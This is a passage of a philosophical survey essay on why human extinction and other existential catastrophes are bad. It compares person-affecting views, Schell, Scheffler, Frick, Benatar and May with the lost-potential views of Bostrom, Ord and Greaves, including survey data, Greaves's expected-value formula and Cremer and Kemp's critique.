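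Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to end the species would wrong the forebears who sacrificed life and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The objection is clever because it accepts that a wrong must be a wrong to somebody. But it works only if we can wrong the dead and if our debt of gratitude to them outweighs the wishes of living people who do not want children, which it may not.

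The person-affecting rule also implies that permanent collapse after a war adds little to the badness of the war, beyond its effects on people already alive. Suppose that a war leaves humanity at subsistence for ever. People born centuries later lead hard lives, but the war changed who met whom, so without it they would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, the war was not worse for them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A defender of the rule can reply that we harm people by bringing them into conditions below some decent minimum, even if they are glad to be alive. But then a collapse with survivors could be far worse than one in which everybody dies, because the survivors' descendants would be harmed.

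## The view that human extinction is a loss beyond the deaths

Many people find that conclusion hard to accept and hold a further-loss view instead. The loss may be the enormous number of good lives that extinction would prevent, but Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* finds something "cold and impersonal" in measuring the loss that way. Mogensen contrasts the wish for more flourishing lives with the wish to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. The writer Jonathan Schell and the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick all give reasons to regret extinction that don't depend on the sum of future welfare. They disagree about what would be lost, and so about whether it matters if humanity ends by choice or gives way to other beings.

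### Schell's second death

In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war, Schell (1982) called extinction a "second death", the death of mankind in addition to the deaths of all the people. To separate the two, he imagined two disasters. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a habitable planet and a few million people, whose descendants might one day restore the population. In the second, a substance released into the environment sterilises everybody and does no other harm.

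The sterilised world loses, among other things, what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called the common world, meaning the cities, institutions, art and science that people inherit, add to and leave behind. It outlasts every individual but depends on the species. Schell's other answer is that human beings are the source of all worth. We judge a tool by its usefulness, a law by its justice and a painting by its beauty, and each standard assumes there are people for whom things can be useful, just or beautiful. He concludes that we cannot judge humanity itself by any of them, and that no cause could justify extinction, because every cause lies within human life. He compares sacrificing the species for one of its ideals to burning down a house in order to redecorate the living room.

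This argument works well against a government that would risk extinction for the sake of liberty, but less well as an account of the loss. If no standard applies to humanity as a whole, we cannot call its end bad either, and Schell admits that we cannot do so "in any simple or unqualified sense". The premise about worth is also doubtful. A deer caught in a forest fire suffers whether or not any human knows of it, and that seems bad for the deer. Schell mentions that animals share many of our needs and desires, but he takes this as a reminder of our connection with other life, not as a second source of worth.

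He would condemn extinction even if everyone on Earth agreed to it, because it would prevent future generations from existing, and they are innocent and nobody consulted them. But nobody can consult them about being born, either. If the lack of consent is an objection to preventing people's existence, it should also be an objection to creating them.

Schell thought that evolution would not produce humans again, and he found it "barely conceivable" that some gifted new animal would one day study our remains. Such an animal would make up for part of the loss, because it could appreciate beauty, which Schell writes goes to waste without a beholder. But human beings, whom he thought different from any other kind of being we know of, would still be gone.

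In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin rejects Schell's argument that nuclear war has a significant chance of causing extinction. That criticism does not refute Schell's view of the second death, since a plague or an asteroid could also cause extinction.

Schell was more troubled by the thought that extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody", since afterwards the living are dead and the unborn never exist to miss anything. He therefore looked for its effects on people who know beforehand that it may come. He thought the last people in the sterilised world would find marriage, politics, art and learning futile. But he refused to value future people merely as an audience for our work, and compared doing so to a philanthropist needing the poor as proof of his own goodness.

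### Scheffler's argument from what people do now

Scheffler based an argument on how the living would react. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. In his first thought experiment, as reconstructed by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, you will live a long and normal life, but you know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would take away the value of many of your projects. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting on a cure that would take sixty years.

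You might be upset only because your family and friends would die in the catastrophe. To rule out this explanation, Scheffler used P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but everyone alive can expect a normal lifespan. A lecture handout on Scheffler (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019) quotes James's description of a world full of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise", where people lose interest even in food, sex and nature.

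Scheffler conjectures that people in these situations would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He infers that these activities matter to us now partly because we take it for granted that others will live after us. Knowing that we ourselves will die does not have the same effect. He concludes that, in one specific sense, the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* reproduces a passage in which he says that the imminent disappearance of the race poses a far greater threat to our ability to lead "value-laden lives" than our own deaths do.

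The first step is a prediction about psychology, and a novel is poor evidence for it. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both scenarios might leave value and meaning largely intact. Playing in a string quartet or nursing a sick friend does not seem to require future generations. With enough such activities, people might lead lives as good as ours, though they would still be sorry that nobody would follow them. Susan Wolf, who replied to Scheffler in the same volume, objected that humanity will die out eventually anyway. If that doesn't make today's activities pointless, it is unclear why an earlier extinction would. A defender of Scheffler can reply that a near end would interrupt projects, whereas an end a billion years from now would leave time to finish them.

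It also matters whether people would only lose confidence in their activities or the activities would be worth less. If the harm is only lost confidence, a sudden end that nobody foresaw would not cause it. The harm would also fall entirely on living people, so someone with a person-affecting view could count it too. The stronger claim is that the value of the activities depends on there being later people. A cancer researcher's work in the year before an unforeseen asteroid would then be worth less than she believed, and extinction would take something from her life besides the years she lost.

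Scheffler's argument counts against voluntary extinction to the extent that the last people would find their lives emptier because of it. If they chose extinction knowingly and filled their time with music and friendship, the argument gives little reason to object. Whether replacing humans with other beings would avoid the loss depends on what those successors care about. A historian who hopes that somebody will read her book might be content with non-human readers if they were interested in its subject. Somebody who wants a village's dialect or religious festival to continue needs successors who will keep it going, so happy beings with no interest in human traditions would not be enough.

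### Frick and the value of humanity itself

Frick denies that possible people have any claim to exist, but he still thinks we should prevent extinction. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has "final value", meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake. He compares it to natural wonders and great works of art, and points to human capacities such as language, moral thought, art and science. He also argues that the right response to this kind of value is often to preserve the thing that has it rather than make more of it. People who love the Grand Canyon want to protect it, but they have no reason to create another. Humanity's final value therefore gives us reason to keep humanity going, but not to create as many happy people as we can.

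A future with a billion people in each generation preserves humanity just as well as one with ten billion, so Frick's conclusion does not depend on huge estimates of how many people might live. The disadvantage is that it provides no number to multiply by the probability of extinction. If a government must choose between preventing a likely war that would kill billions and an unlikely plague that would kill everybody, Frick's premises imply that the plague would destroy something beyond the lives lost, but they don't settle whether that is worth a million lives or a billion.

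An opponent of this view may doubt that anything has value once nobody is left to value it. Richard Routley's "last man" thought experiment tests that doubt. The sole survivor of a disaster painlessly destroys every living thing he can before he dies. Most people think he does something wrong, although no human will ever miss what he destroyed. Anyone who shares that reaction already accepts that a thing's value can outlast the people who appreciate it, but it is a further claim that humanity has this kind of value.

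Unanimous consent does not remove final value. If all the heirs to a Rembrandt agree to burn it, none of them can complain, but they have still destroyed a masterpiece. Frick's argument therefore gives a reason against voluntary extinction, though other reasons can outweigh it. Hardly anyone would force people to have children to keep the species alive. Someone could accept the argument and conclude that voluntary extinction would be a great pity but not wrong.

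Whether replacement would be a loss depends on what "humanity" means. Frick raises the question at the end of his paper but, as the essay *‘Humanity’* points out, gives no positive answer. *‘Humanity’* says that most people, when pressed, don't think humanity is simply all living humans. They seem to treat it as something like a corporate body, separate from its members. A university can survive the death of everyone who founded it, and humanity in this sense might survive in descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens*, which it couldn't do if it were a biological species.

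### How the public judges extinction

The experiments that confirmed Parfit's prediction also show how easily people's answers change when the question changes. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everybody. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and total death worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Choosing the last two counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

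The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each participant saw one version of the question.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, nothing added | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
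| People become sterile instead | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People die, and any survivors' future is very good | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out participants who gave some other ranking, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the first version. Counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British figures to 19 per cent in the first row and 67 per cent in the last, so the exclusions do not explain the shift.

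Schubert and colleagues think that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. To weaken that sympathy, they asked about zebras instead of humans, and about sterilisation instead of death. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both cases. In the United States, the effect of sterilisation was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Making 80 per cent of the world infertile would still harm a vast number of living people who want children. The zebra result may instead reflect people's habit of thinking of wild animals as species to conserve. If so, many people already value a species in roughly the way Frick values humanity, but don't think of their own species like that unless prompted.

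The largest effect came from the version with a very good future, in which humanity recovers and then lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression. This suggests that many people care about how good the future would be, not only about whether there are humans in it. But this version also changed the description of extinction, adding that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. A participant moved by the loss of culture would give the same answer as one moved by the loss of happiness, so the experiment cannot separate Schell's reason from a concern with future welfare.

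In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people between 2022 and 2024 about whether extinction would be bad and why. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. This fits the view that extinction is a loss beyond the deaths, although the researchers did not repeat the comparison with a disaster that leaves survivors.

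Most people still would not put preventing extinction first. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it alone, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that it should be society's very highest priority, but another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction came first. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. In one experiment, participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it came first. This roughly halved the probability they required for extinction, but did not change how they ranked it against other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change their priorities either.

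No survey can settle whether extinction is a loss beyond the deaths, because most people can be wrong about a moral question. Surveys can test claims about what people think, including Scheffler's first step, but these surveys asked how bad extinction would be, not whether people would give up their work. Their results also weaken any appeal to common sense, because the same public gave answers that a person-affecting theorist can cite (the first row of the table) and answers that Parfit's followers can cite (the last row). When a reminder about the long term changes an answer, the participant may have overlooked the future before, or may have taken the reminder as a hint about what the experimenters wanted to hear. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They call this suggestive, which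 seems right, since people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways too.

### The case for welcoming extinction

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, and better still if it happened soon, provided it happened because people stopped having children and not because anyone was killed. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he compares a person's existence with her never existing. If she exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. By this reasoning, bringing someone into existence harms her even if her life is blissful except for a single pinprick. Benatar also thinks most lives are much worse than the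 people living them believe.

He supports the asymmetry by pointing to judgments it would explain, such as the familiar one that we should not create miserable children but need not create happy ones. It would also explain why we feel sorry for people who suffer on a distant island but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

Critics reply that Benatar applies different standards to pain and pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good with nobody there to enjoy it, then the absence of pleasure can presumably be bad with nobody there to miss it. If both require an actual person, never existing has no advantage. A simpler, person-affecting explanation of the judgment about children is that only the miserable child would have a complaint, which explains the difference without assuming that the child who was never born is better off.

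Benatar's argument concerns harm to the people who come into existence, so somebody could accept all of it and still agree with Frick that the end of humanity would destroy something valuable. Benatar accepts that the last generation would suffer, much as James's characters do, and considers whether people might have a few more children for a time so that the population shrinks less painfully.

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, a 2018 essay in the *New York Times*, the philosopher Todd May says that extinction would be a tragedy because art, science and human reason would be lost. But he also thinks the world might be better without us, because of what we do to other animals. He points to climate change, habitat destruction and factory farming, which brings vast numbers of animals into miserable lives, and sees no sign that this will stop. To weigh the loss against the harm to animals,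 he asks how much animal suffering we would accept to save Shakespeare. He doesn't conclude that living people should kill themselves, because they would suffer and lose things they value. The case against creating new people seems to him much stronger.

May's argument depends on a forecast of how humans will treat animals. If humanity lasts for a million years and gives up factory farming within the next two hundred, the cruelty he describes will have taken up one five-thousandth of that time. Humans may also be the only species that could ever reduce the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals would suffer even without us, though we could equally spread these harms to other planets. Together, these replies make it much harder to be confident that animals would be better off without us, though neither shows that they would be worse off.

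May doubts that the loss would outweigh the harm, though he does not deny that there would be a loss. Frick can treat this as a question of how much weight to give humanity's value, but Schell can't, because he denies that any standard can measure humanity's worth.

### A good future without humans

In Torres's case of good extinction, a wiser species gradually replaces humans. People who value humanity's potential, in the broad sense that includes what successors achieve, have little to regret, because the future keeps nearly all the value it could have had. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can agree that this is a splendid future and still believe that something valuable has been lost. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Similarly, a linguist may mourn a language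 even though the last speaker's grandchildren speak another one perfectly well.

The two concerns also lead to different conclusions in the opposite case, where a war leaves survivors at subsistence level for ever. The survivors can still make music, tell stories and argue about right and wrong, so what Frick wants to preserve is largely still there. But someone concerned with humanity's potential will think that most of what mattered has been lost.

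## The view that what matters is humanity's lost potential

Judging the survivors this way means comparing their lives with everything humanity might have achieved without the war. This comparison matters most on the third main view of catastrophe, whose best-known defenders are Bostrom and Ord. On this view, extinction is terrible because it ends a future that could have been enormously valuable, and an event that ruins the future while leaving people alive can be about as bad.

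### How much the future could hold

Bostrom starts from Parfit's remark that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people can live on it at any one time, each for a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million for every person alive today. The estimates grow much larger if people leave Earth or future minds run on computers. The last figure below comes from *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper on the value lost by delaying technological development.

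| Who lives in the future | Bostrom's lower estimate |
|---|---|
| Biological humans who never leave Earth | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives |
| Mainly minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁵² lives |

Even on the smallest estimate, lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, it would be worth 80. Bostrom then assumes the largest estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and finds that a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. His figures give a result ten billion times larger than that, but the error hardly matters because both totals are far larger than the number of people who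 have ever lived.

These sums depend on ethical assumptions. Bostrom supposes that a life usually has significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also supposes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists, which person-affecting theories deny.

From this, Bostrom derives "maxipok", the rule that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims. He distinguishes it from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom says this second rule implies that we should all start partying, because we can never rule out extinction completely and following the rule would mean acting as though it were certain.

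On this view, a gigadeath followed by full recovery is mainly a delay, and a delay matters little. A civilisation spreading through space would take billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually have, so Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief". He also thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. Many readers will find this conclusion chilling, but anyone who accepts his assumptions and his numbers will find it hard to avoid.

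### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He divides existential catastrophes into three types according to what gets locked in. Extinction leaves a world without humans. An unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation, for example after a war that leaves survivors at subsistence for ever. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value, such as a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow.

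In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord argues that the danger is recent because technology has for the first time given humanity the power to destroy its entire future, while humanity's wisdom has grown only falteringly.

Bostrom's 2013 classification has four classes and relies on the idea of "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In the first class, humanity goes extinct before reaching maturity. In the second, "permanent stagnation", it survives but never reaches maturity. In a "flawed realisation", humanity reaches maturity but gets only a small part of the possible value, as when unconscious machines replace people and build a wealthy world with nobody to enjoy it. In "subsequent ruination", humanity makes a good start with mature technology but later loses everything, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks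 we need not worry about this last class in practice, because all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good shape.

Permanent stagnation includes collapse, but progress might also level off somewhat above today's standard of living and stay there, with nobody starving or oppressed. Ord would also count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him admitting that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may ruin the rest of their life.

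### Greaves's definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when one means extinction, because everybody understands the term. Greaves explains why extinction does not work as a definition of existential catastrophe. She first tries "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which is meant to exclude a late end after a long and successful history, and a change into an equally intelligent and sentient species. Under this definition, descendants who have settled other planets still count as survivors, but unrelated aliens do not.

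The improved version is still too narrow, because it leaves out every catastrophe with survivors. Besides dictatorship and collapse, Greaves mentions extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support but doesn't make humanity go extinct any sooner. If the population stayed at a tenth of its former size for a billion years, nine-tenths of the people who might have lived in that time would never exist.

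Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anybody survives it. One can judge how bad an event is by its actual results or by the results one could expect when it happened, and these may differ. In *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves people about a 1 per cent chance of ever overthrowing it. If badness depends on the value actually lost, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasts, so nobody living under it can be sure whether it was one. If badness depends on the loss of expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if the regime later falls.

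Greaves considers both approaches reasonable but prefers expected value, partly because of the worry about trivial acts, such as helping someone across a road, that happen to lead to disaster. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, would exclude these acts. But it would also exclude extinction, because most of the harm in an existential catastrophe is spread over the long future that follows.

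The definition can be written as a formula. Let EV be the expected value of the future before an event, EV(C) its expected value if the event C happens, and EV(X) its expected value if humanity instead goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

In words, the loss from the event must be more than a fraction α of the loss from immediate and painless extinction. The choice of α is discretionary, and Greaves would accept 0.9 or 0.5.

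Suppose that the future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and α is 0.5. An event then has to cost more than 50 to qualify. A dictatorship takes over. There is a 1 per cent chance that it will end, in which case the future will again be worth 100, and a 99 per cent chance that it will last, in which case the future will be worth 5. The expected value after the takeover is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

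The takeover causes a loss of 94.05, so it is an existential catastrophe, and it would also be one if α were 0.9. But the best possible future is still worth 100, which is one reason Greaves does not equate humanity's potential with the best future still open to it.

One could instead define potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this definition. She argues that we worry about dictatorships largely because we do not expect people to act that well, so assuming that they will makes the danger disappear. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value.

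If people do overthrow the regime, expected value rises from 5.95 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life on Earth may have been one. A historian writing after the overthrow can then call the takeover a catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe, without pretending that the takeover was harmless because things turned out well.

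The formula measures losses against extinction so that events we could never influence do not distort the result. If distant aliens who will never meet us have a future worth 1,000, the dictatorship's takeover would reduce the total value of the universe from 1,100 to 1,005.95, a loss of less than 9 per cent. But human extinction would reduce that total by only 100, so the loss from the takeover is still about 94 per cent as large as the loss from extinction.

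### Bad news and bad events

Greaves's case *Secret lock-in* shows that the phrase "if the event C happens" has to be interpreted carefully. In it, people reasonably hope to overthrow a dictatorship, and only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology makes this impossible. Suppose everybody later finds out. Greaves thinks that the dictatorship's takeover was the existential catastrophe and that the discovery only revealed it.

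Some invented numbers show how the discovery could be mistaken for a catastrophe. Before the discovery, people think there is a 90 per cent chance that the regime will fall, leaving a future worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is permanent, leaving a future worth 5. The expected value of the future is 90.5, and it drops to 5 when they learn that the regime is permanent. The loss of 85.5 is far more than half of 90.5, so the formula seems to make the discovery an existential catastrophe in its own right.

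The mistake is like blaming a barometer for a storm. If we learn that the needle has dropped, we should expect bad weather, but pushing the needle down would not bring rain. Inferring the weather from the needle is what philosophers call "conditioning", in which we suppose that we have learned something and revise everything else to match. Greaves prefers "counterfactual imaging", in which we suppose that the event is made to happen and change only what it would cause. Finding evidence that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so under imaging the chance of permanence stays at 10 per cent, the expected value stays at 90.5, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

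The takeover itself qualifies if we describe it as the start of a permanent dictatorship, since the future is then worth only 5. If we describe it as the start of a dictatorship and use the public's 90 per cent chance of escape, the expected loss is only 9.5 and it does not qualify. Whether an event meets the definition therefore still depends partly on how we choose to describe it.

The result also depends on which probabilities go into the formula. Greaves favours evidential probabilities, which are those the available evidence supports, whatever anybody believes. These change as evidence comes in, which creates a problem for past events. If everybody has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then supposing in 2023 that it took over changes no probabilities, and the formula gives a loss of zero. One possible solution is to use the evidence that was available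 just before the event.

One could also use objective chances, such as the chance of nuclear war that President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even" during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *Secret lock-in*, the objective chance of escape would be tiny from the start, no matter who knew about it. But the same event may have different chances in physics, biology and political science, and one would have to choose between them. Greaves thinks this makes objective chances unhelpfully complicated, though she does not consider the matter settled.

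In her third case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century, all of whom live lives of torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants. The sadist dies, and things return to normal from 2200. If their suffering is worth −100 and the rest of the future is worth 100, the total falls to 0, so the episode is as bad as extinction.

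Greaves calls the case unrealistic, and her preferred definition excludes it by requiring the loss of expected value to be permanent as well as large. The dangers people worry about in practice would permanently lower the value of the future, whereas in this case people in 2200 would still have nearly everything ahead of them. She adds this condition to focus attention on realistic cases, and excluding the sadist's crime does not make it any less terrible.

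### Disagreement about what counts as potential

All these definitions require somebody to say what makes a future valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers have done so in a way most people would not accept. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living that go beyond the human. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, however many people that takes. Strong longtermists think that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold even one of these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6 per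 cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp imagine humans living sustainably and as equals for the next billion years, but without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this failure to reach technological maturity is permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. They expect many people to find that unintuitive. They also ask why a permanent return to life without agriculture must destroy humanity's potential, since someone who values freedom or equality might disagree.

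Bostrom admits that his concept is partly evaluative. He says that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination involve value judgments, but that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria. One could in principle check whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity without deciding whether that was good. But choosing technological maturity as the test is itself a judgment about what matters, and the billion years of equality show how much depends on that choice.

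He also points out that some value judgments are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would approve of a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Cotton-Barratt and Ord go further and let "value" mean whatever we care about. Under their definition, someone who values equality above technology can give the billion peaceful years a high score. Cremer and Kemp think this openness may hide values that Bostrom at least states plainly. They note that although Ord's book is neutral about potential, he writes admiringly in its last chapter about space settlement and the transformation of human beings.

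The best reply to their criticism may be that we do not yet need to know what the ideal future is. Bostrom argues that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it later. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with its potential. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because we cannot tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. Some choices also cannot wait, such as whether to slow down technology, which a transhumanist may see as a threat to humanity's future and someone else may see as the best protection.

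The argument from keeping options open gives a strong reason to avoid extinction and permanent dictatorship, since both would prevent people with almost any values from pursuing those values. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. The argument gives a much weaker reason to avoid the peaceful plateau. If people there could take up technology again whenever they liked, they would lose their options only by making an irrevocable choice.

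Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. He argues that even if everybody agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future. Cremer and Kemp, who want the public to have far more say over which risks are worth taking, could answer that a small group of experts would be no less likely to make that mistake.

Bostrom also argues that one need not be a utilitarian to care about humanity's future. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes that future as a vast project, or network of projects, that people share. It includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just society and the wish for one's grandchildren to have grandchildren of their own. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty. On this view, an event that ended or drastically curtailed it would be a serious loss even if nobody added up future lives.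 Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction, but they deny that these theories make the deep future overwhelmingly important. Adams's account also doesn't include a number as large as 10¹⁶.

A different complaint, made in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, is that existential risk studies shows a "stunning lack of attention" to research on genocide. The chapter partly blames the narrowness of Bostrom's terms. A search for "genocide" in JSTOR, an archive mainly of humanities and social science research, returned 43,926 results, while "existential risk" returned little more than 100. Bostrom did mention genocide in his 2002 paper, where he classed the annihilation of a people as a "local terminal" risk, meaning that it is final for its victims but does not threaten humanity as a whole. The category is reasonable, but maxipok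 gives no weight to such a crime unless it changes the chance of an existential catastrophe.

The bad extinction that Torres described, in which copies of an extremist's mind kill everyone and then flourish, raises the same difficulty in an extreme form. The future is full of happy minds, so little potential may be lost, even though the whole human race was murdered. Bostrom could answer that he counts every premature extinction scenario as existential, but this fits poorly with his definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include the copies. The better answer is that maxipok was never meant to cover all of morality, so the murders can be monstrous even if the future goes well.

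Cremer and Kemp would separate the subject into four parts. Two would cover the ethical questions of how bad extinction is and which kinds of society are worth having. The other two would cover the causes of global catastrophes and the causes of extinction. This separation works better for extinction than for dystopia. Scientists can study extinction without a theory of what makes it bad, but they cannot study the causes of dystopia until somebody has said which societies count as dystopias. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with societies that most theories of value would condemn.

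### The line between recoverable and unrecoverable

Even people who share the same values may disagree about how much has to be lost. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague but says most of our potential must be gone, with very little left. The Convergence Analysis post that quotes him would require the loss of "the vast majority". An event that reduced a future worth 100 to 40 would meet Greaves's lower threshold but probably not Ord's. Greaves doesn't object to the lack of a precise threshold, because the concept itself is vague and a precise number would give a false impression.

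Cremer and Kemp object that vagueness makes rigorous risk assessment impossible. They ask how severe the destruction must be, how likely it must be to last and how probable the event must be before it counts as an existential risk. More fundamentally, they argue that nobody understands societies well enough to say which disasters would be permanent. Economists struggle to predict national income a year ahead, and forecasters reliably get population growth wrong, so it seems optimistic to think anybody can foresee whether a civilisation would recover over thousands of years.

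In an early paper, Bostrom wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Later in the paper, he counted an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because "we can't be sure that it wouldn't" exterminate humanity. If that uncertainty is enough, the smaller war might qualify too; otherwise, he needs to say how probable the disaster must be.

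A defender can answer that the line matters less if we compare expected losses directly, because we then don't have to decide which events count as existential disasters. An event that destroys 49 per cent of the future's value is almost as bad as one that destroys 51 per cent, whatever we call them. The term can still have clear cases without an exact boundary, just as some men are clearly bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

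Maxipok reintroduces the threshold, however, because anyone following it must maximise the chance of avoiding every disaster above that threshold. Suppose that extinction would mean a loss of 100 and a lesser disaster a loss of 40, which is below the threshold of 50. One programme would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, for an expected gain of 1. Another would cut the chance of the lesser disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, for an expected gain of 2. Someone following maxipok would choose the first programme, though the second has twice the expected value. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* similarly argues that the vocabulary has entrenched what began as rules of thumb and draws people away from calculating expected value.

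Calculating the expected loss directly does not answer the objection about ignorance. Suppose the future after a collapse is worthless unless humanity fully recovers. If the chance of full recovery is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 40 per cent of humanity's potential, which falls short of the threshold for an existential disaster. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 60 per cent, which meets the threshold. Nobody has good enough evidence to tell these two chances apart, so confident claims about whether a particular collapse would be existential are unjustified.

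Ord partly allows for this by treating some global catastrophes as "risk factors", which make it more likely that something else will destroy humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp consider this more moderate than Bostrom's approach but doubt that anyone can separate direct risks from indirect ones so neatly.

### Futures worse than extinction

Authors who give special priority to reducing suffering have a more basic objection, which is that some futures would be worse than no future at all. If a dictatorship filled the world with people living in constant agony, the value of the future might be −500 instead of 5. Greaves's formula covers this case, because a fall from 100 to −500 is six times as large as the fall from extinction. But calling both outcomes "existential" hides the difference between them, and following a rule that treats every existential catastrophe as equally worth avoiding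 can lead to bad decisions.

Imagine a policy that removes a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Suppose that in eight of those ten percentage points humanity goes on to a future worth 100, and in the other two it ends up in the dictatorship worth −500. The chance of an OK outcome rises by eight points, so maxipok recommends the policy. But the change in expected value is

0.08 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = −2

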